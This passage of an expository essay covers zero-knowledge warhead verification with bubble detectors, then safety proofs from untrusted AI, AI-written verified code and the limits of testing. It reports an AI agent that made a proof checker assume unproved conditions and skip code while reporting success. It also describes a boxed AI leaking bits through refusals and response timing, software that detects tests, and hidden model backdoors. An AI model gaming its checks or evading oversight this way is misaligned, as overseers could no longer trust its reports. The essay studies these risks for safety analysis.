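The noise must not reveal anything either. If the host put exactly 300 bubbles in every detector, all the variation would come from the neutrons that passed through the warhead. Random counts of this kind, called Poisson counts, have a variance equal to their average, so the readings would have a variance of 700. After enough measurements, the inspector could work out the secret number from the scatter. The host avoids this by using a neutron source for the preload too, which gives it an average of 300 and a variance of 300.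 The total then has a variance of 1,000 whatever the warhead looks like.

This protects only a host who follows the rules. If the items differ, the pattern of high and low readings reveals something about them, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

### What a dishonest host could try

A host with a substitute that adds 800 bubbles could preload one detector with 200 instead of 300. If the inspector put that detector behind the substitute, both readings would be 1,000. If she put it behind the reference, the reference would read 900 and the substitute 1,100. The host cannot know which she will choose, so each round has about a 50 per cent chance of exposing the fraud. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 95 per cent after five rounds. In this example, the host would have about a 1 in 32 chance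 of going undetected through all five.

The host could also compromise by preloading both detectors with 250. The reference would read 950 and the substitute 1,050, each only 1.6 standard deviations from 1,000. But over ten exposures, the totals would be about 9,500 and 10,500, each five standard deviations from the expected 10,000.

The inspector can test several items at once. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider one reference and nine items, all nine of them fake. The host's best plan is to supply nine preloads that suit the fakes and one that suits the reference. The inspector will happen to give the reference its own preload one time in ten. If a mismatch also has a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the host escapes with probability

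0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A test that catches cheating four times out of five may be enough to deter a government from trying it. The inspector can reduce the one-in-five chance of missing it by repeating the test.

### The experiment with metal cubes

In 2014 the evidence for the protocol came from computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues later tested the measurement with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They built a stand-in for the reference warhead from two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel, hid it under an aluminium hood, and placed seven bubble detectors behind it. For each arrangement of cubes, they added up each detector's bubbles over ten exposures and compared the total with 1,191, the number it would have produced with nothing in the beam.

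| Item under the hood | Chance that a matching item would give readings at least this far off |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right sides swapped | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The first three substitutes were obvious. The last was borderline. An inspector would have caught it by rejecting any result below 5 per cent, but not by rejecting only those below 1 per cent. A stricter inspector would catch more fakes but also reject more genuine items, so the two sides would have to agree on a threshold in advance. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold or repeated tests for differences this small.

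The detectors always held the correct preload for the reference, so the experiment did not test whether a host could cheat by matching a false preload to a substitute. It also used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material. Glaser and his co-authors acknowledge that the fast neutrons in this experiment cause fission at similar rates in uranium-235, the main fuel of a uranium bomb, and uranium-238, which cannot sustain the same chain reaction. A carefully made fake containing uranium-238 instead of uranium-235 might therefore be harder to detect. They suggest that slower neutrons may be needed as well.

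### Later tests with uranium

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a different method that uses much slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own characteristic energies. To hide the design, the host places a sheet of nuclear material of secret thickness in the beam along with the warhead. The inspector can at most work out the combined amount of material in the sheet and the warhead, which sets an upper limit on the amount in the warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports an experiment and a calculation that one or two kilograms of plutonium in the sheet would make this limit too high to be useful.

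Kowitt and colleagues have since tested a version of this method on real uranium. The reference was a thin foil of highly enriched uranium, which is mostly uranium-235, and the fake was a plate of depleted uranium, which is almost all uranium-238. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so the researchers could select neutrons of a particular energy by their arrival time. They divided the count at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly by the count at an energy where neither isotope does. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted, a difference of about six standard errors.

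They also replaced the computer with about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to check individually with X-rays. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The inspecting side could supply ten copies of the instrument, and the host could take apart eight to look for hidden recorders. If two copies had recorders, both would escape this check only one time in 45. But a single copy with a recorder would escape one time in five, so the host would have reason to ask for more than ten copies. The researchers have not yet tested the new instrument on plutonium, on realistic warhead shapes or on fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

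In methods like MIT's, the readings depend on the object, so they could reveal more as they accumulate. Fichtlscherer and colleagues studied a related MIT scheme in which X-rays pass through the warhead and a detector records a single number. One number reveals almost nothing about the shape, but in simulations the researchers reconstructed the layers of simple round objects from 1,030 such numbers, each with 1 per cent noise. They assumed a perfectly symmetrical object with a known centre and left out the secret sheet, so a real warhead would probably be harder to reconstruct. A treaty using such a method would still need to limit the number of measurements. With preloaded detectors, further measurements reveal nothing new as long as the items match and the equipment works perfectly.

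### What both sides have to trust

An equipment failure could reveal an honest host's secret. If the neutron source in the earlier example failed to switch on, the detector would still read 300, and the inspector could subtract this from 1,000 to get the secret 700. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review of the *Nature* paper, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories warn of this and of smaller errors. If the warhead sat slightly to one side of its expected position, its edges would show up as neighbouring high and low readings, and a misalignment too small to notice in one test could become visible over many. They suggest mixing the detectors together before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector cannot tell where each reading came from.

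Glaser and Goldston propose that the two sides photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host could then check the detectors in private for leaks of design information and release them only if the readings were flat. The inspector could compare them with the photographs to make sure the host had not altered the detectors.

The inspector also has to trust the detectors, but she can test them. In the procedure Philippe and colleagues describe, she takes some home before the inspection to check how they respond to neutrons. After the inspection, she can have others pressurized to remove the bubbles and then exposed again. Both sides also measure the beam with their own instruments.

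The hardest step is establishing that the reference warhead is real. If every item the host presented were an empty container, they would all match, as Marleau and colleagues point out. Taking the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile discourages this fraud, because the host would have to weaken its own forces by putting decoys on a tenth of its missiles to have even a 10 per cent chance of the reference being a decoy. But the reference must also be present at every later inspection, and someone has to guard it between inspections for as long as the treaty lasts.

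Marleau and colleagues doubt that the procedure is a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic sense. A computer can repeat a cryptographic test thousands of times in seconds, but a neutron measurement may take hours, and they think many more than tens of measurements per warhead would be impractical. The 90 exposures needed to catch the close imitation above would probably be too many. They also note that a zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who takes part, since anyone could have faked the record, while two countries that disarm usually want to convince the rest of the world too. Some guarantees from cryptography may therefore not carry over, but the central feature does. The inspector makes an unpredictable choice after the host has committed to its preloads, and she learns little from a successful test beyond the match.

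### Sameness and safety

A match with the reference warhead does not show that either object works or is safe to store or take apart. If the reference had a faulty detonator and the neutron measurement could not detect the fault, a perfect copy would pass with the same fault. An arms inspector can accept these limits because she only wants to know that the host is giving up the same kind of weapon it had deployed. She also needs another way to find out whether the host has undeclared warheads elsewhere, since measuring the declared ones cannot reveal them.

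Philippe and colleagues suggest that physical comparisons of this kind could protect other private information, such as DNA in forensic tests. In principle, a regulator could use the same approach to check a drug whose formula is too dangerous to publish. If the regulator kept sealed tablets from the batch used in a successful trial, a blind comparison could show that a new batch matched them without revealing the formula to its staff.

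Such a test would have to measure the right properties. Glucose and fructose contain the same atoms in the same numbers, so a beam that detected only the kinds and amounts of atoms could not tell them apart. The test could also miss small impurities. If a tablet let through 700 of 1,000 neutrons, adding a thousandth more material would change the count by less than one, far below the noise of 32. Yet a thousandth of a tablet could be a dangerous amount of some poisons.

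Even a perfect comparison would show only that the original trial's results apply to the new batch, which would also share any fault the trial missed. Infants would still have developed intussusception if every dose of RotaShield had been identical to the doses in its trials. Similarly, if a secret medical device had a fault that appeared after ten years or only in response to a hidden signal, a blind comparison would confirm that each new device matched the one the regulator had tested without revealing the fault they shared.

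## Requiring safety proofs from an untrusted AI

Unlike a blind comparison, a proof about a device's software can rule out certain faults in every copy, even if the author wanted to include one. Some researchers therefore propose using powerful, untrusted AI systems if each answer comes with a proof that a simple checker accepts.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one takes little computation, and a checker for one well-known proof language can be written in only 300 lines of Python. The user could therefore accept a proved answer without knowing the AI's goals. The AI would invent the method, write the program and prove it correct, while people, with AI help, would write the specification.

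Tegmark and Omohundro want machines to require safety proofs too. In their example, terrorists ask an AI to design a virus. Design software would release only designs with a safety proof, DNA synthesizers would make only sequences with one, and drones would not take off without one. They compare this with drug approval, in which a company has to prove to the FDA that its product meets safety standards. But the FDA accepts statistical evidence from trials, and nobody has ever proved mathematically that a drug is safe.

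*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a more general scheme with three parts, each of which can be weak or strong.

| Part | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what an AI's output will cause | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model formally derived from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | A formal statement of everything people might want |
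| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

A proof needs a world model to cover what happens to people. Without one, it can cover only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

### Asking only mathematical questions

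Two forum posts avoid the need for a world model by asking the AI only mathematical questions. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* proposes connecting a sealed AI to a proof checker. People never see the proofs and learn only whether the AI proved a statement, disproved it or gave up. An AI that can choose among several acceptable answers might pick the one that suits its own goals, and this design removes nearly all of that choice.

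The AI can still choose to give up, so the post suggests shutting it down if it does so more than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose it could answer all of 1,000 questions but declines ten. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten, so its choice could encode about 78 bits, or about ten letters of text. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats such refusals as a potentially fatal problem, because the AI could use them to steer people towards different questions. The AI could also send signals through its response times, so the post proposes releasing every answer after a fixed delay.

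People usually want more than a yes or no. Unlike the prime factors of 8051, a program that sorts a list isn't unique, so the AI can choose which one to supply. In one post's example, it supplies a program that sorts correctly and also starts a nuclear war. The other post suggests asking for the shortest acceptable answer, or the alphabetically first if there are several. People can extract that answer one bit at a time, first asking whether any acceptable answer of that length begins with 0, then asking a similar question for each later bit. A 1,000-bit answer takes about 1,000 questions. An interactive proof can confirm each "no", as it did for the lock that no combination opens. The AI then has no choice of answer, although the shortest program might still do harm by accident.

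According to the post on pivotal acts, such an AI could clearly design software to a specification, but this would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Designing molecular machines might be enough, but the author does not know whether anyone could specify them mathematically.

### Programs that come with proofs

Software is the most promising use of these ideas. In the 1990s George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which a supplier sends a program together with a proof that it is safe to run. Suppose a program looks up items in a list of ten. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what the proof must show, in this case that every position requested is between 1 and 10. It runs the program only if the proof shows this. If someone alters the program so that it requests position 11, the old proof no longer shows that the program is safe, and the computer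 won't run it. The user therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier or the network.

AI systems have become much better at writing such proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof in Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) or Lean. Dafny and Verus leave most proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the AI has to supply more of them itself.

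| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model, 2025 | Best single model, 2025 | A newer result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% | 92.7% of 782 existing programs that lacked proof hints |
| Rust | 44% | 30.9% | 7.8% of attempts at contest problems |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% | 95.0% of 423 tasks |

The last column covers different tasks from the others, so it does not mean that AI got worse at Rust. In the Rust test, AI agents also had to write the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports the Lean result, which covers 423 of the original tasks. The best model of 2025 had solved 22.5 per cent of these, and GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent under the original rules. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, build on its failed attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60.3 per cent with ten calls to the model and 95.0 per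 cent with 50.

Other work with Lean shows the same benefit from feedback. *Eureka* (2026) reports that general-purpose models solved 10.6 to 19.6 per cent of one set of 189 programming tasks, even with 128 attempts each, while every AI agent that revised its work after Lean's error messages solved at least 84.7 per cent. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents improved 156 of 189 programs and proved that each new version gives the same output as the old one for every input. The old program served as the specification, so nobody had to write one. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents moved an entire verified compiler into Lean in six weeks. Success still depends heavily on the task. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.6 per cent of one set of tasks but only 22.2 per cent of another.

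A high success rate can also hide weak specifications. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system in which the checker accepted 99.1 per cent of programs. Nearly 95 per cent of the accepted programs had no statement of what the result should be, because the instructions had not asked for one. For these, the checker had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. In the team's own system, every proof referred to an explicit specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of the verified programs still failed tests that the AI had not seen. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak.

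A correct program can still be useless if its specification leaves out a requirement. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 contest problems of medium difficulty. Only six of those programs passed the contest's tests, while 44 were too slow and two used too much memory.

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language for high-reliability systems, and prove 49,280 conditions about it. He estimates this took 20 to 40 times less human time than working by hand, although the estimate rests on a single comparison. One program combined two ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. It passed every proof because nobody had stated the correct order as a condition, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted messages with other software.

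One of Philipp's agents also cheated. When it could not prove some conditions, it told the checker to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from checking in many places. A person caught it both times. The checker's logic was sound, but the agent could change what the checker assumed and which code it skipped, so a user who does not trust the supplier has to control both.

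### An insulin pump with a proof

Suppose an AI writes the software for an insulin pump and proves that no dose exceeds 10 units. The program might calculate a dose *x* in some complicated way and then deliver whichever is smaller, *x* or 10. The proof is easy, because the smaller of *x* and 10 is never more than 10. It is valid even if the calculation of *x* is nonsense.

The guarantee covers every reading the sensor could send, including combinations that no tester would try, but it is narrow. The pump could still deliver 10 units every five minutes, or 120 in an hour, which could easily kill the patient. A program that never delivered any insulin would also satisfy the specification, although some patients would die without it.

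A better specification would limit the total over any four hours to 10 units. The program can ensure this by adding up the previous 47 doses and never delivering more than what is left of the 10 units. But an adult might need 8 units for a large meal. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, 8 units without food would lower it by up to 400, which is more than most people's entire glucose level. A limit high enough for meals is therefore too high to prevent a fatal dose at other times.

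To prove something about the patient, the AI needs a model of the sensor and the body. Suppose that the sensor is never wrong by more than 20, that one unit lowers glucose by at most 50, and that no earlier insulin is still acting. To keep glucose at 70 or above when the sensor reads 200, the program can deliver at most

(200 − 20 − 70) ÷ 50 = 2.2 units

If exercise has made the patient more sensitive, so that one unit lowers glucose by 75, the same dose could take a true level of 180 down to 15, which can be fatal. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false. The designer could instead assume that one unit lowers glucose by up to 150, to cover small children and unusual days. The maximum dose would then be 0.73 units, too little to treat many adults properly.

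The proof also assumes that the motor delivers what the software requests, that the clock is right and that the reservoir contains insulin of the expected strength, although some insulin is five times as concentrated as the usual kind. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including such doubts in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a result proved over *n* steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With 105,120 doses a year and ε equal to one in a million, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for the year. Someone still has to check by measurement that one in a million is the right figure.

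### Whether anyone can model the world

Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the lack of adequate models. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

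Biology is much harder to model. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made up of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some harms take years to appear. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares the biology required to "a thousand years of progress". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells.

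They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. This is a good answer to someone who wants to rely on testing alone. They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But the AI's model might be one that no person could read or check, and an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one plan, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

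Theory has made engineering safer. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the forces better. Dickson agrees that models can produce useful estimates of this kind, but objects to calling them guarantees.

Narrower claims are easier to defend. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine can check an order against a list without a model of the human body. It would be valuable, but it would not stop an AI from designing a pathogen that is not on the list.

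Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. FlashProve can solve this problem for an AI model's replies, because it ties each reply to a fixed set of weights. For a physical machine, inspectors would face the same difficulty as with warheads, where a comparison detects only the differences it can measure.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

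Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, rejected the whole approach in his 2022 post *AGI Ruin*. In his view, no answer is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world from the next dangerous AI. An answer that powerful would work through parts of the world that people understand poorly, so they could not foresee its effects by inspecting it.

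John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected later that year to the idea that checking is generally easier than finding. Factoring fits because it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists define by their easily checked answers. For other problems, checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

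In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answers this kind of objection by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. A user can refuse any program that comes without a proof. This rule is sound but incomplete, since it also rejects harmless programs whose authors could not prove them safe. The FAR.AI speaker thinks this would sacrifice too much, and that developers who limited themselves to verified software would lose to those who built general AI.

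Young proves in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of one kind of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This is a serious obstacle for a user working alone, but every "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. A supplier who has found the certificate can give it to the user, who then only has to check it.

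Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who have both led AI safety research at OpenAI, are more optimistic about checking. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 that in almost every field of research, recognizing good work is much easier than producing it. Leike pointed out the same year that a reviewer can read a paper in hours even though it took months to produce, and that people can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one.

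Leike's examples work best when faults become obvious in use. Wentworth's counterexample is the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through other gaps, but many buyers are satisfied and never notice. Scientific peer reviewers also usually assume that authors did not invent their data, an assumption that a reviewer could not make about an untrusted AI's work.

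Christiano and Leike are probably right about most ordinary research, where people can repeat an experiment or try out a design. Yudkowsky was writing about plans that people get only one chance to try, so this does not refute him. Several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which shows that people can check an answer far beyond their understanding. People could check this one because its statements fit in about twenty lines. Nobody knows how to state precisely, at any length, that a plan will leave the world safe.

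### When the author knows the test

Testing is the alternative when no proof is available, but passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the software's author is hostile. Suppose that a pump's software gives a dangerous dose on one day in 100, and testers run it for 10,000 simulated days. If the fault is accidental, the chance of missing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. This calculation assumes that the fault is as likely to appear on a test day as on any other. A hostile author who knows how the test works can violate that assumption by making the software behave well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

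Let *e* be the share of real days on which the software misbehaves, and *q* the share of test days that it cannot tell from real ones. The chance that *n* days of testing reveal nothing is

(1 − *q* × *e*)ⁿ

If the software fails to recognize one test day in 100, the chance of missing the fault rises to 37 per cent. If it recognizes them all, *q* is zero and no amount of testing will reveal the fault. The formula has the same form as the one for delayed harms, but here the software's author chooses the share that a trial could detect, whereas for delayed harms that share depended on biology.

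In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, when the software did not detect a test.

Testers can do the same with AI by making tests resemble real use and continuing to check after release. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable system might still find differences between tests and real use. Some real users also look for weaknesses. OpenAI and outside experts tested one version of ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

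An inspector who looks inside the system may find the part that detects the test. But cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect certain flaws hidden in trained models.

If a proof covers every input, the author can't break the specification in an untested case. But a hostile author can still choose the worst behaviour the specification allows. If the specification only limits the pump to 10 units in four hours, an honest programmer would normally make it deliver far less to a patient whose glucose was already low. A hostile one could make it deliver all 10 units at that moment, and the proof would still be valid.
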